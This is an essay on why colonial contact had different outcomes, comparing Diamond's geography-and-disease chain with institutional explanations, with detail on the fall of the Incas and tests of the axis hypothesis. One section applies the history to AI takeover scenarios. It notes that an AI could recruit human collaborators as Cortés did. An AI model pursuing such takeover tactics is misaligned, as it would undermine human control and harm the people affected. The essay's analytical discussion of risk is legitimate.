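# Why contact between unequal societies ended so differently: geography, disease, institutions, and what carries over to AI

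## What is to be explained, and the kinds of explanation on offer

Between 1492 and the First World War, European states took control of almost all of the Americas and Australasia, most of Africa and much of Asia. Scholars still disagree about why they could, and why the results differed so much from place to place. Jared Diamond, a biologist turned geographer, emphasises geography and disease. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson emphasise the rules that colonisers set up or kept, work that won them the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Many historians think both accounts are too simple. More recently, people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have taken up the question because they see European expansion as a precedent for what happens when a more capable party arrives among less capable ones.

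Contact between unequal societies had very different results. Aztec and Inca rulers each governed millions of people but lost power within a few years of the first Spanish expedition to reach them. Portuguese ships were trading along the western coast of tropical Africa before Columbus sailed, yet Dahomey kept its independence until 1894, Benin until 1897 and the Ashanti Confederacy until 1900. In the Pacific, Britain treated Māori and Aboriginal Australians differently. Māori chiefs signed a treaty with the British Crown in 1840, many Māori later fought the Crown's troops to hold their land, and from 1868 Māori had their own seats in the colony's parliament. The Crown signed no treaty with Aboriginal Australians and took the continent as though nobody owned it.

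How far each of these peoples lagged behind Europe does not predict how contact ended for them. The Incas had a centralised state that built roads, provided famine relief and kept records on knotted ropes, as Acemoğlu and Robinson point out in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), yet it fell centuries before African kingdoms a fraction of its size.

### Three outcomes

The outcome of contact between two long-separated societies has three parts: who came to rule, what happened to the weaker people, and how rich the territory later was. Writers often treat these as one question, but an explanation of one can be no help in explaining the others.

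Peru and New Zealand show that European rule, native survival and present-day wealth can combine in different ways. Europeans came to rule both places. They took control of Peru quickly, and a great many native people died, but the survivors' descendants make up much of the population today, and the country has a middling income. The British came late to New Zealand and settled in large numbers. Māori are now a minority there, and the country is rich. *Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) found that the colonised places that were relatively prosperous in 1500 are relatively poor now, and vice versa. The paper warns in a footnote that this finding concerns places. The first inhabitants of North America and New Zealand did not become rich, and many of them did not survive colonisation.

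The sharpest quarrel is over whether an explanation of conquest also explains wealth. Acemoğlu and Robinson grant that Diamond has a powerful approach to his own puzzle, why the continents were so unequal five hundred years ago, but deny that it explains incomes today. By their estimate, the average Spaniard at the time of the conquest was probably less than twice as rich as a subject of the Inca Empire; by 2012 the average Spaniard was more than six times richer than the average Peruvian. If the Incas had been held back by a lack of wheat, horses and the technology that developed around them, the gap should have closed once those things arrived, but it widened.

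Diamond does not accept that his argument stops at the conquest. Replying to Acemoglu and Robinson in The New York Review of Books in 2012, he wrote that the timing of the Neolithic Revolution, the shift from foraging to farming, accounts for about half of the differences in prosperity around the world today. He called geography an additional perspective, not an alternative one. In the review that started the exchange, he had also attributed perhaps 50 percent to institutions. The two shares can overlap. If early farming gave some regions early states, and those states left better institutions behind, then the same income differences are counted under both geography and institutions, and there is no clear answer to which explains more.

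### The explanations

Geographic explanations make two different claims. Diamond's original claim, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), concerns which continents had wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and it mainly explains who was in a position to conquer whom. The second, which the economist Jeffrey Sachs has pressed and Diamond has since taken up, is that tropical diseases and poor soils hold incomes down now. By Diamond's figures in The New York Review of Books, a skilled worker in Zambia who finishes training at thirty could expect about ten productive years before dying, while one in the United States, Europe or Japan could expect thirty-five before retiring. His opponents answer that life expectancy has risen enormously in many countries since the 1940s without the faster growth this argument implies. Their objection applies only to the second claim, so even if it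 is correct, Diamond could still be right about the conquest of Peru.

Biological explanations start from disease. Smallpox reached American populations in which no living person had been exposed to it, which historians call a virgin-soil epidemic. In tropical Africa, disease favored the inhabitants instead, as malaria and yellow fever killed European newcomers. Diamond includes germs in his geographic explanation because crowded farming societies sustained epidemic diseases, some of which had evolved from the germs of their livestock. But one can hold that disease decided a particular conquest without accepting his account of where the diseases came from.

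In the institutional explanation, institutions are the rules, formal or customary, that determine who may own, work, trade and govern. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) takes its definition from the economist Douglass North, who called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". Extractive institutions let a few take from the many, and leave most people at risk of losing whatever they build or save. Inclusive institutions protect property and opportunity widely. The argument is that where Europeans set up extractive rules, few people had reason to invest, and the territory stayed poor when industry arrived.

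Rules that make a country poor can last because the people who choose them may do better under them. In the 2005 account, those who hold political power choose the economic rules, which decide who will be rich later, and wealth then helps the same group keep its power. The elite could in principle give up its privileges in return for compensation, but neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain. An elite that stays in charge can reverse its reforms once unrest ends, and a population that has won power can stop paying the compensation. The Nobel Prize organisation's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* (2024) gives this commitment problem as the reason societies get stuck with such rules. Societies do sometimes escape them, when a new technology or a change abroad shifts the balance of power, or when a mass movement frightens the elite enough.

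Other researchers point to population size. A large, well-connected population has more inventors and teachers, so its cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill built up over generations beyond what one person could invent, should grow faster. A small, isolated population may even lose techniques it once had. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a recent consensus among economists around a closely related idea, that dense populations help growth by encouraging the discovery and exchange of ideas. They then challenge it with five centuries of evidence that, among former colonies, the densely populated ones did worse. This is fair evidence against a general rule that density makes places rich, but it hardly bears on why one side had ocean-going ships and the other did not.

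Many historians distrust the search for a single main cause. They point to politics and contingency, such as the choices of particular rulers, feuds inside the weaker society, alliances, and luck. Such critics object to the inevitability in Diamond's story. In *Yali's Question*, the anthropologists Errington and Gewertz sum up that story as one in which the native peoples of the New World fell "eventually and inevitably".

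How much luck mattered depends on which outcome is being explained. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Aztecs could have beaten Hernán Cortés had events gone only slightly differently, but that in the long run they had no realistic chance against a determined European campaign. Both claims can be true, because an accident may decide which expedition wins, and in what year, without changing who eventually rules. Even then, a delay could matter a great deal to the losing side, because the empire they faced later would have different laws and medicine.

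### Proximate causes, ultimate causes and natural experiments

Some of these explanations are compatible because they concern different levels of causation. Proximate causes are the immediate causes of an event. For the fall of the Incas, Diamond's list includes horses, guns, steel swords, ships, writing, political organisation and epidemic disease. Ultimate causes are the older ones that explain why one side had those things. Economists similarly separate proximate from fundamental causes of growth. Acemoglu and colleagues quote North and Robert Thomas, who wrote that innovation, education, capital accumulation and similar factors "are not causes of growth; they are growth". Factories and engineers do make a country rich, but we still have to explain why it has them.

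There is no clear point at which to stop tracing causes further back. In 2012 Diamond complained that his opponents stop at institutions and write as if good ones had appeared at random. They replied that geography and disease had sometimes influenced institutions, as their own research with Johnson showed, but that most of the variation today came from historical processes that scholars can trace. Diamond was not persuaded. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about how far back an explanation must go to be satisfying.

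Nobody can rerun the conquest of Peru without the horses, so the nearest substitute is a natural experiment, a comparison in which history varied one factor while others stayed much the same. Acemoglu and colleagues use the division of Korea into two countries with very different economic institutions. Another example is Nogales, a city cut in half by a fence along the border between the United States and Mexico. The climate is the same on both sides, many long-term residents share ancestors, and people eat similar food and listen to similar music, but those on the northern side are considerably better off. Other natural experiments instead follow one people into different surroundings, as when Polynesian settlers carried a common culture to islands that varied greatly in size and soil.

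Comparisons like these always depend on why the factor varied, and colonial institutions did not vary at random. By the Nobel Prize organisation's own account, Europeans settled in larger numbers where the native population was sparse and where disease killed fewer settlers, so the colonies that got better institutions already differed from the rest before Europeans made any laws there. The Nogales comparison is also limited, because the fence separates two whole countries with different budgets, trading partners and courts. It is good evidence against climate as the cause of the gap between the two sides, but weaker evidence about which of the many differences between the countries produced it.

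### The analogy with AI

The colonial record may predict what happens if advanced AI systems come to stand to humanity roughly as colonisers stood to the peoples they colonised, with much greater capability and with aims that do not match ours. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, based a well-known version of this argument on the careers of three Iberian commanders, but cautioned that one set of historical cases is suggestive and proves nothing about AI.

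The three outcomes are also separate for AI. A forecast that AI will make the world enormously rich is about the territory, and it leaves open who will control the wealth and what will happen to everyone else. A place can prosper without most of its first inhabitants, as North America did.

Some writers argue from the death toll without examining its causes. In a blog post, Fleischer (2025) says indigenous populations fell by 90 percent within a century of contact, attributes the losses to diseases that Europeans brought, and concludes that AI will probably do the same to us. This conclusion does not follow, because on that account people died from germs they had never been exposed to, and AI systems carry no germs. Someone might use AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system might make one itself, but that would be a weapon that has to be built and released, whereas smallpox could spread without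 anyone intending it. The 90 percent figure therefore gives no reason to think AI is more or less likely to kill people.

A more careful tally would not fix the argument. It would have to count Dahomey and Benin alongside Mexico and Peru, and the forecast would then depend on which cases the author included. It would also treat every case as equally relevant, even though a conquest decided by infection and one decided by a disputed succession have quite different implications for AI.

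A historical cause carries over to AI if its mechanism could also operate between AI systems and people. The infection of people with no immunity fails that test. The recruitment of local allies may well pass it. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* lists reliance on collaborators among the methods of Cortés that an AI system could also use, and the mechanism requires only that a newcomer, even one without a body, has something that some people want. A proximate cause can also carry over without its ultimate cause. If better organisation helped the Spaniards win in Peru, it could help an AI system too, even though the AI system's organisation would not come from the early domestication of wheat and cattle.

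## Peru in 1532 and Diamond's chain of causes

The fall of the Inca Empire is Diamond's main example of how people from one continent came to rule another. He starts with one afternoon in 1532 and asks why the Spaniards had what the Incas lacked. He traces the causes back to the wild plants and animals that each continent had at the end of the last Ice Age.

### The capture of Atahualpa

Francisco Pizarro reached the highland town of Cajamarca in November 1532 with 62 horsemen and 106 foot soldiers. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, was camped outside with an army of uncertain size. *Guns, Germs, and Steel* gives 80,000, but *The Evolution of Guns and Germs* (Diamond, 2010), a short version of the same argument, gives about 40,000.

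The empire had barely come out of a civil war. Huayna Capac, the previous ruler, died in about 1527, and his eldest son died soon afterwards. Two other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, fought over the succession. In April 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar near Cuzco, the capital, which had backed him. They were still in the south, holding the city, when the Spaniards appeared.

Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town square and hid his men in the buildings around it. Atahualpa came with some 6,000 unarmed men, according to the economic historian Fourie in *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?* A friar told Atahualpa through an interpreter that the pope had granted his kingdom to the Spaniards, and handed him a Bible. When Atahualpa refused to submit, the Spaniards fired their few cannon and charged. They killed two or three thousand people, lost no soldiers,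 and took Atahualpa alive.

Atahualpa offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver in return for his freedom. For months his subjects carried treasure to Cajamarca, and his armies, which took orders from him personally, did not attack. Atahualpa ordered Huáscar's killing from captivity. Pizarro took the ransom but executed Atahualpa in July 1533, so both claimants to the throne were dead within a year of the Spaniards' arrival.

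The conquest took another four decades. Pizarro marched on Cuzco with thousands of Cañari, Chachapoya and Huanca allies, whose peoples the Incas had subdued only a few generations earlier. He installed puppet rulers, one of whom, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for ten months. When the siege failed, Manco withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where he and his sons kept a small Inca state going until 1572.

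In *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, the archaeologist Covey (2019) objects that popular accounts, especially Diamond's, turn the ambush into a battle of world-changing significance. More cautious historians treat it as an important moment in a long conquest. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* similarly lists local alliances, disease and the civil war alongside superior technology.

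Covey's objection weakens Cajamarca as evidence that steel and horses could beat an Inca army, because the Spaniards ambushed unarmed attendants there. The siege of Cuzco in 1536 is better evidence. By then the Incas had seen cavalry, and they chose when to attack and greatly outnumbered the defenders, but they still lost. However, native auxiliaries fought beside the Spaniards there too, and nobody can say how the garrison would have done without them.

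### What killed Huayna Capac?

The civil war was Pizarro's greatest piece of luck, unless Europeans had unknowingly caused it, as they did in the usual account. According to PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*, the website of the television series based on Diamond's book, smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, spread south ahead of the Spaniards, killed Huayna Capac and so started the war between his sons.

McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". A broad range of sources describes the first outbreak in Mexico and the death of an Aztec ruler from it. The evidence for Peru is mostly brief remarks in chronicles, few of which say outright that smallpox killed Huayna Capac.

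Other readers of the chronicles have found more support for smallpox. A research report from the Inter-American Institute cites an older survey in which most of the best-regarded chroniclers named it. But one early writer reported fevers, while noting that others said smallpox or measles. Another described chills that grew worse over several days after the ruler bathed in a lake. The report itself proposes bartonellosis, a bacterial infection native to the Andes that sandflies carry.

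Genetic evidence has settled part of the matter. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) describes the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas, recovered from two people buried in northern Chile. The virus was related to European strains. But the burials date from some time between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, so they cannot show that smallpox had arrived by 1527. The evidence on Huayna Capac remains inconclusive, as CIDRAP's news report *Telltale DNA* acknowledges.

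Much of Diamond's explanation of 1532 depends on whether smallpox killed Huayna Capac. If it did, the civil war can be traced through the disease to the crowded farming societies of Eurasia. If an Andean infection killed him, the Spaniards were just lucky in their timing, and geography does not explain the civil war, the circumstance that helped them most.

Disease still mattered after the conquest. Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show that the population fell by about half in some thirty years. He blamed part of the loss on forced labour, hunger and violence, and noted that such conditions make epidemics more likely.

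### From wild species to warhorses

Around 11,000 BC, people on every continent still lived by hunting and gathering. Diamond argues that they had very unequal chances of developing farming. To compare those chances, he counts the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds, which are the most promising ancestors for cereals, and the large wild mammals that might have become livestock. He defines large mammals as plant-eating or omnivorous land species that weigh more than 100 pounds (45 kg) on average.

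| Region | Heavy-seeded wild grasses | Candidate large mammals | Large mammals domesticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and North Africa | 39 | 72 | 13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 51 | 0 |
| The Americas | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Thirty-three of Eurasia's 39 grasses grow in western Asia, Europe and North Africa, and only six in East Asia. The only large American animal that people domesticated was the ancestor of the llama and alpaca. America once had horses and camels too, but more than 80 percent of its large mammal species died out about 13,000 years ago. Diamond thinks the first people to arrive probably exterminated them.

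Sub-Saharan Africa is the hard case to explain because none of its 51 candidate species was domesticated. At Eurasia's rate of success, about nine would have been. Either the animals were harder to tame or Africans made less effort to tame them, and Diamond argues that the animals were harder to tame. A useful species must eat what people can supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a manageable temper, accept a dominant leader and stay calm inside a fence. Failing any one of these requirements rules it out.

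This argument risks being circular, since the clearest sign that a species was unsuitable is that nobody domesticated it. But independent evidence supports the argument. Even with modern science, breeders have domesticated no important new large species. African peoples also took up cattle, sheep and goats once those animals arrived from the north, so they had no aversion to herding.

In the next links of Diamond's chain, food production leads to larger populations. *Farmer Power*, a chapter of *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, estimates that an acre of farmland typically feeds 10 to 100 times as many people as the same acre feeds by hunting and gathering. Livestock raise the yield further. The first farmers of central Europe, shortly before 5000 BC, had only digging sticks and could work only light soils. More than a thousand years later, ox-drawn ploughs let farmers work heavy soils too. Settled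 life also raises the birth rate. Mothers who have to carry their toddlers from camp to camp have children about four years apart, while many farming mothers have one every two years.

Settled people can also store food and guard it. Whoever controls the store can tax it and feed people who grow nothing, such as officials, soldiers, smiths and scribes. Large farming societies therefore developed governments that could sustain a war, and craftsmen with time to improve metal tools and weapons. By 1500 some of these states could build and pay for ocean-going ships and print what earlier voyagers had found. Horses gave a more direct advantage, because people who had learned to ride them could form a cavalry.

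Diamond also uses writing to explain why Atahualpa walked into the trap. He suggests that the Incas were less able to foresee treachery because they had no written records of how other peoples had practiced it over thousands of years. This is the most speculative step in the argument. Pizarro could not read, so any benefit of writing had to reach him through the people around him, and literate rulers have walked into traps too. Atahualpa had also just won a civil war and was facing fewer than 200 strangers, which is enough to explain his overconfidence.

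The Incas had already reached most of the stages in this chain. They had productive crops, storehouses, a labour tax, a professional administration and large armies, but they lacked horses, iron, writing and ocean-going ships. Diamond therefore has to explain why development came later in Peru than in parts of Eurasia. He notes that the mass production of copper tools was only beginning to spread through the Andes in the centuries before 1500, about 5,000 years after it had started to spread in parts of Eurasia. He attributes the delay partly to the shortage of domesticated species and partly to the shape of the continent.

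### The axis hypothesis and its tests

Eurasia is widest from east to west, whereas the Americas and Africa are longest from north to south. Places at the same latitude have the same day length and often a similar climate, so a crop or animal that does well in one can move to another without much adaptation. The axis hypothesis is that crops, livestock and inventions therefore spread faster across Eurasia than across the other continents.

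Diamond gives many examples. Wheat, sheep and cattle spread both east and west from the Middle East, and chickens reached Europe from South-east Asia. In the Americas, turkeys never spread from Mexico to the Andes, and llamas never reached Mexico. Maize took thousands of years to adapt to North America's short summers, and the Mississippi Valley had no populous farming society until about AD 1000. In Africa, herders had brought livestock to the northern edge of the Serengeti soon after 3000 BC, but the animals took another 2,000 years to reach the south of the continent. Writing also failed to spread from Mexico to the Incas.

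Hand-picked examples cannot establish a general rule, and there are too few continents to compare statistically, so researchers have looked for evidence of the effect on a smaller scale.

Laitin, Moortgat and Robinson (2012) used languages to test whether people and customs spread more easily from east to west than from north to south. If they do, one group should more often absorb its neighbours in countries that are wide from east to west, and fewer local languages should survive in those countries. According to an account of the study from UNC Libraries, the researchers compared the shapes of 147 countries with the share of their historically indigenous languages still in use, and found that wider countries had kept a smaller share.

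The effect was small. Dienekes (2012), a blog on human prehistory, quotes an example from Nature's coverage: Mongolia, twice as wide as it is tall, should have 5 percent fewer surviving languages than Angola, which is roughly square, and Peru, twice as tall as it is wide, should have 5 percent more. Because politics helps determine a country's shape, it is reassuring that the study also tested artificial geographic units, according to its abstract, which the economist Bellemare (2012) reprints in *Geography and Culture*. Even so, language survival today depends heavily on schools and governments, which makes it a distant proxy for the spread of wheat.

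Most other tests have had similar results. Güldemann and Hammarström (2019), in *Linguistic Axis-Effects*, found support for an east-west bias in how language families spread. Marginal Revolution's *Evidence for the Continental Axis Hypothesis* collects several more tests. Ramachandran and Rosenberg found a similar pattern in human genes, but both genes and languages track the movement of people and are weak evidence about technology. Olsson and Hibbs found that countries on wide landmasses have higher incomes today, but their result does not show why.

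Pavlik and Young came closest to testing Diamond's claim itself. They used estimates of which technologies people had adopted in ancient and early modern times in the territory of each present-day country, and measured how closely each country's level of technology followed its neighbours'. The link was generally stronger with neighbours to the east and west than with those to the north and south. This is good evidence that technology spread more readily east and west, but climate need not be the reason, since trade routes and empires ran east and west too.

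Unlike the studies above, Chira, Gray and Botero (2024), in *Geography is not destiny*, checked whether Eurasia is more uniform than other continents. They tested both parts of Diamond's claim: that environmental differences hinder the spread of culture, and that these differences are smaller in Eurasia along the routes by which farming could have spread.

For the first half, they took 1,094 traditional societies from a database of ethnographic records, leaving out islands, and paired each with its 100 nearest neighbours. For each of 54 cultural traits, such as the main source of food or the rules of inheritance, they modelled the odds that the two societies in a pair were alike on it. The models allowed for common ancestry, estimated from a family tree of languages, and for the chance that a society had picked up the trait from another society closer by.

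Chira and colleagues measured the environment between two societies with what geographers call a least-cost path. A computer divides the land into a grid of squares half a degree across. Starting from society A, it gives each square a penalty based on how much its climate differs from the climate at A, then finds the route to society B with the lowest total penalty. It repeats the search from B to A and averages the two results. The researchers did this separately for temperature, aridity and the steepness of the terrain. This method is better than comparing only the two endpoints, because two river valleys with identical climates may have a desert between them. It is also better than drawing a straight line, because a crop can spread around the desert if a route exists.

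The first half of Diamond's claim held up. Societies were less likely to share traits when the land between them was hard to cross or its climate varied greatly, and difficulty of travel usually mattered more than climate. Pairs of societies with different climates were less likely to keep the same kind of livestock. But differences in temperature did not significantly reduce the odds of growing the same main crop, which is awkward for Diamond's theory because its best examples are crops. The reason may be that farmers adapt their plants and water their fields.

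The second half did not hold up. Chira and colleagues compared 16 areas where people had independently domesticated plants or animals. They measured the barriers between societies in each area and their nearest neighbours, and also between those societies and the nearest ones at least 2,500 kilometres away. The Eurasian areas did not have consistently lower barriers. The Fertile Crescent, Diamond's favoured starting point, had unusually high aridity barriers because its river-watered land is surrounded by desert. Parts of China had low aridity barriers but difficult terrain. Eurasia had no clear advantage under reconstructed climates for 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago either.

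This is the best test so far, and it seriously weakens the hypothesis, though Diamond could still be right because of limits in the method. The climate scores include temperature and rainfall but not day length, which depends on latitude alone and which he considers a main obstacle for crops. The study also averages the barriers between each society and 100 neighbours in every direction. A crop needs only one good route to spread, so a region with an easy corridor to the west and desert on its other sides would score badly even though its wheat could reach Europe.

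The study also measures obstacles to spread, not how fast anything spread. Chira and colleagues accept that farming spread quickly across Europe and southern Asia, and slowly from its centres in the Americas and Africa. If Eurasia's barriers were no lower, something else must explain the difference, such as more travel, denser populations or a better set of crops and animals to pass on.

The test also doesn't address Diamond's claim about the supply of domesticates, which Chira and colleagues call one of his least controversial ideas. Even if the axis had no effect, Eurasia would still have had 13 large domestic mammals and the Americas one.

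### What the chain can explain

The links from farming to dense populations and from dense populations to states have the strongest support, much of it from the Incas. People in the Andes and Mexico had no contact with Eurasia but went through much the same sequence of crops, towns, taxes and armies, so the sequence is unlikely to be an accident of one region's history. The link from wild horses to cavalry is nearly as secure, since people without horses could not have had cavalry.

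The evidence is thinner for the link from states to guns and ships. Dozens of Eurasian societies had wheat or rice, cattle, cities and scribes, and China had gunpowder first, yet the expedition that reached Cajamarca in 1532 was Spanish. Diamond's causes favour Eurasia as a whole, so they explain why no Inca fleet reached Spain, but not why the conquerors came from Spain rather than China or the Ottoman Empire.

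The chain makes the conquest of Peru likely but leaves its details open. People with horses and steel would probably have defeated people without them sooner or later. The date and ease of the first victory owed much to a disputed succession, which may or may not have been connected to European germs. The Cañari and the Spaniards' other allies had their own reasons to fight the Incas, which came from recent Andean politics.

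The chain explains less of what happened to the Incas' subjects afterwards. It can account for their lack of immunity to Old World diseases, but the labour drafts and violence that Covey describes were Spanish policies that a different government could have rejected.

Diamond's chain is weakest at explaining Peru's later wealth. Olsson and Hibbs found a correlation between wide landmasses and income, but it might reflect something else that Europe and East Asia have in common. Acemoğlu and Robinson point out that Peru fell further behind Spain after wheat and horses had arrived, which the chain doesn't explain.

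## The charge of environmental determinism against Diamond

*Guns, Germs, and Steel* won a Pulitzer Prize, and by 2005 it had sold more than a million copies and was on many college reading lists (Jaschik, 2005, *The Debate About Jared Diamond's Guns, Germs, and Steel*). Many geographers and anthropologists disliked it, and they usually accuse Diamond of environmental determinism, the view that physical surroundings fix the course of societies and leave little to choice, politics or chance.

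Critics who make this charge may mean that Diamond has his facts wrong, that he allows too few causes, that he explains quick events by slow causes, or that he excuses the colonisers. Not all of these objections threaten his main claim, which is that by 1500 Eurasians were far more likely to conquer the peoples of other continents than to be conquered by them, because of the plants, animals and routes their continent offered rather than inborn ability. That claim fails if enough of his facts are wrong, but a reader could decide that Diamond excuses Pizarro too readily and still accept it.

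### Why geographers were ready to object

Geographers had made similar arguments before and regretted them. The American Ellen Semple, who studied in Leipzig under Friedrich Ratzel, opened *Influences of Geographic Environment* (1911) by calling humans a product of the earth's surface. She described northern Europeans as energetic and provident, and Mediterranean peoples as easygoing and emotional. She thought the Mediterranean traits became serious racial faults among Africans near the equator.

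Ellsworth Huntington, of Yale, tried to measure the effect of climate in *Civilization and Climate* (1915). He used the output of factory workers and the marks of students to estimate which weather made people most energetic, and mapped the world's climates by that standard. He then asked scholars to grade the world's regions by their level of civilisation, and the two maps looked much alike. But most of those scholars were Europeans or North Americans, who may have given higher grades to regions like their own.

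The anthropologist Franz Boas, who had trained in physics and geography, lived among the Inuit of Baffin Island in the 1880s. He later pointed out that the Inuit and the Chukchi of north-eastern Siberia lived in similar Arctic country, yet the Inuit hunted while many Chukchi herded reindeer. In France, the geographer Paul Vidal de la Blache and the historian Lucien Febvre defended possibilism, the view that nature offers people a range of ways to live and that people choose among them. Carl Sauer, at Berkeley from the 1920s, taught geographers to study landscapes as things people had made from their surroundings, which reversed the direction of influence in Semple's argument.

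Later geographers also came to think that determinism had been politically convenient. Peet (1985), in *The Social Origins of Environmental Determinism*, argued that social theories both explain and justify the existing order. He thought this was mainly because scholars depend on that order for their living and so tend to sympathise with it, and less because of paid propaganda.

Many geographers greeted the new environmental arguments with scepticism and surprise, according to *Environmentalist thinking and/in geography* (2010). Some were much ruder. David Correia recounts that the geographer Andrew Sluyter called Diamond's work "junk science" in the journal Antipode in 2003, and that Paul Robbins said Diamond had harnessed fascinating evidence to "an explanatory dead horse". Sluyter thought opportunists could win renown by reviving determinism as a "quick and dirty" way to join the natural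 and social sciences.

Diamond's argument only partly resembles environmental determinism, and resembling a discredited doctrine would not make it false. Semple and Huntington used climate to explain why some peoples were supposedly more capable than others, whereas Diamond uses wild grasses and mammals to explain why equally capable peoples ended up with different tools, animals and germs. Sluyter's complaint is stronger as a criticism of method, because anyone who explains societies only by their natural environment will miss causes within the societies themselves.

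### Whether the facts are wrong

In *Environmentalism and Eurocentrism* (1999), the geographer James Blaut made the most detailed attack on Diamond's evidence. He thought Diamond had selected and arranged his examples so that history seemed to move naturally from the Middle East to Europe.

Blaut disputes the order in which Diamond says farming began. Diamond dates it to about 8500 BC in the Fertile Crescent, 7500 BC in China and 7000 BC in New Guinea. Blaut replies that archaeologists have dug far more in the Middle East than in the tropics, and that plant remains survive better in dry ground than in humid soil. The objection is fair, and the gaps of 1,000 to 1,500 years are small enough that correcting for this bias could change the order. It weakens Diamond's explanation of conquest less, because even if New Guineans had farmed first, they would still have had no native animal that they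 could ride or harness to a plough.

Blaut also denies that crops had much trouble moving north and south. Native Americans grew maize from Peru to Canada, people grew wheat as far south as Ethiopia, and sorghum spread from Africa to temperate parts of Asia. But Diamond's claim is about speed, and a crop's eventual range does not show how long it took to spread, which in the case of maize reaching Canada was a long time. The statistical tests of the axis hypothesis are better evidence than examples chosen by either man, and they support only part of the hypothesis.

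Blaut's most interesting arguments are about places where people did not farm. The Khoi of southern Africa kept livestock but grew no crops before Europeans arrived. Diamond argues that the tropical crops of their Xhosa neighbours were unsuited to the Cape's winter rains, and that Mediterranean crops could not spread through the tropics to reach the Cape. Blaut answers that most Khoi land was too dry for any rain-fed crop, that the Khoi must have known how the Xhosa farmed, and that they sensibly chose to remain herders. His explanation includes the Khoi's own choice, but it still depends heavily on rainfall.

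Australia is a harder case for Diamond, because only the narrow Torres Strait, with islands along the way, separates Cape York from New Guinea, where people had farmed for thousands of years. Blaut thinks Aboriginal Australians probably did not take up farming because they were managing well without it. If so, an ultimate cause of their small numbers when the British began to settle there in 1788 was a decision about how to live, not a shortage of plants or contacts. Diamond thinks the continent had too little to domesticate. In *A Conversation with Jared Diamond* (Laichas 2005), he says that some Aboriginal groups seemed to be moving towards farming by processing small seeds. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people have less reason to give up hunting and gathering where the local plants make farming unrewarding.

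In that interview, Diamond called Blaut's views "absolutely extreme" and said he had found a few dozen factual errors on a page, but he named none and did not answer Blaut point by point. Blaut's criticisms still do not refute most of Diamond's main claim. They weaken Diamond's ranking of early farming centres and his account of Australia, but barely affect his argument about Eurasia's advantage in large domestic mammals.

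### Whether there are too few causes

In 1997 the historian William McNeill reviewed Diamond's book for The New York Review of Books. He praised it and accepted its general account of environmental differences, but thought it left too little room for what he called "cultural autonomy". In his view, people live by shared beliefs and symbols, which change their societies and their surroundings. McNeill agreed that food supplies had closely constrained early societies, when people had few techniques and little organisation. He disagreed mainly about what happened later, as people found ways around those constraints.

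Diamond replied that over hundreds of generations, and across the thousands of societies on a large continent, cultural differences are "sifted" by competition until they approach the limits set by the environment. If one society refuses a useful crop or weapon for religious reasons and a neighbour accepts it, the neighbour may grow in numbers or strength, and the first society must then copy its neighbour, move or risk conquest. A peculiar belief can therefore persist for centuries in one valley without holding back the whole continent.

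McNeill was not persuaded. In a reply quoted in a later review of the book, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, he objected that people alter their environment much more powerfully than any other species, through learned behaviour that differs between cultures. Both men have a point. Competition can explain why useful inventions eventually spread across Eurasia, but it needs many societies in contact and a long time to work, so it is much less useful for explaining what one government did in a particular century.

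The historian J. R. McNeill, William McNeill's son, gave an example of culture's influence in *The World According to Jared Diamond* (2001). Cattle became important in Europe and fundamental in India but mattered little in China, though much of China suited them. He attributed the difference to Chinese social and economic conditions. The example counts against the idea that a similar climate is enough for an animal to spread. It does not show that culture could have given the Incas cattle, since nobody in the Americas had seen any before Europeans arrived.

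The younger McNeill also doubted that Eurasia's dominance was much of a puzzle. About 80 percent of humanity had lived there for the past 3,000 years, so he would expect most powerful societies to be Eurasian even if power were distributed at random. Diamond argued vigorously against this when the two met at a conference in 2000. One good reply is that Eurasia's large population was itself partly a result of early and productive farming. Population size would then be part of Diamond's explanation rather than an alternative to it.

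Diamond denies that he ignores culture. He told Laichas that the whole book is about culture, because it is about how people's ways of life responded to different surroundings. This does not fully answer the objection, because Diamond treats culture mostly as a result of the environment, while William McNeill thought it was also a cause in its own right. But adding culture as a cause would overturn Diamond's main claim only if culture also explained why some continents fell so far behind others, and McNeill did not argue that it did.

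### Slow causes and quick events

Diamond says that different questions need different time scales. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, excerpted in oook.info's *Guns, Germs and Steel and beyond* (2026), he wrote that understanding the Second World War requires studying the cultures of European countries in the decades before it, while understanding why Eurasians destroyed Native American societies requires studying 13,000 years of differences between their environments. He told Laichas that choice is more prominent in his later book *Collapse* because it concerns problems within particular societies, whereas *Guns, Germs, and Steel* compares whole continents.

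Diamond does not always keep to this division. In an interview for National Geographic's *Guns, Germs and Steel* (2005), he said no Spaniard died at Cajamarca because the Spaniards had steel swords and the Incas had wooden clubs. But the Incas in the square were unarmed, and the supply of wild grasses in 11,000 BC cannot explain why the ambush succeeded.

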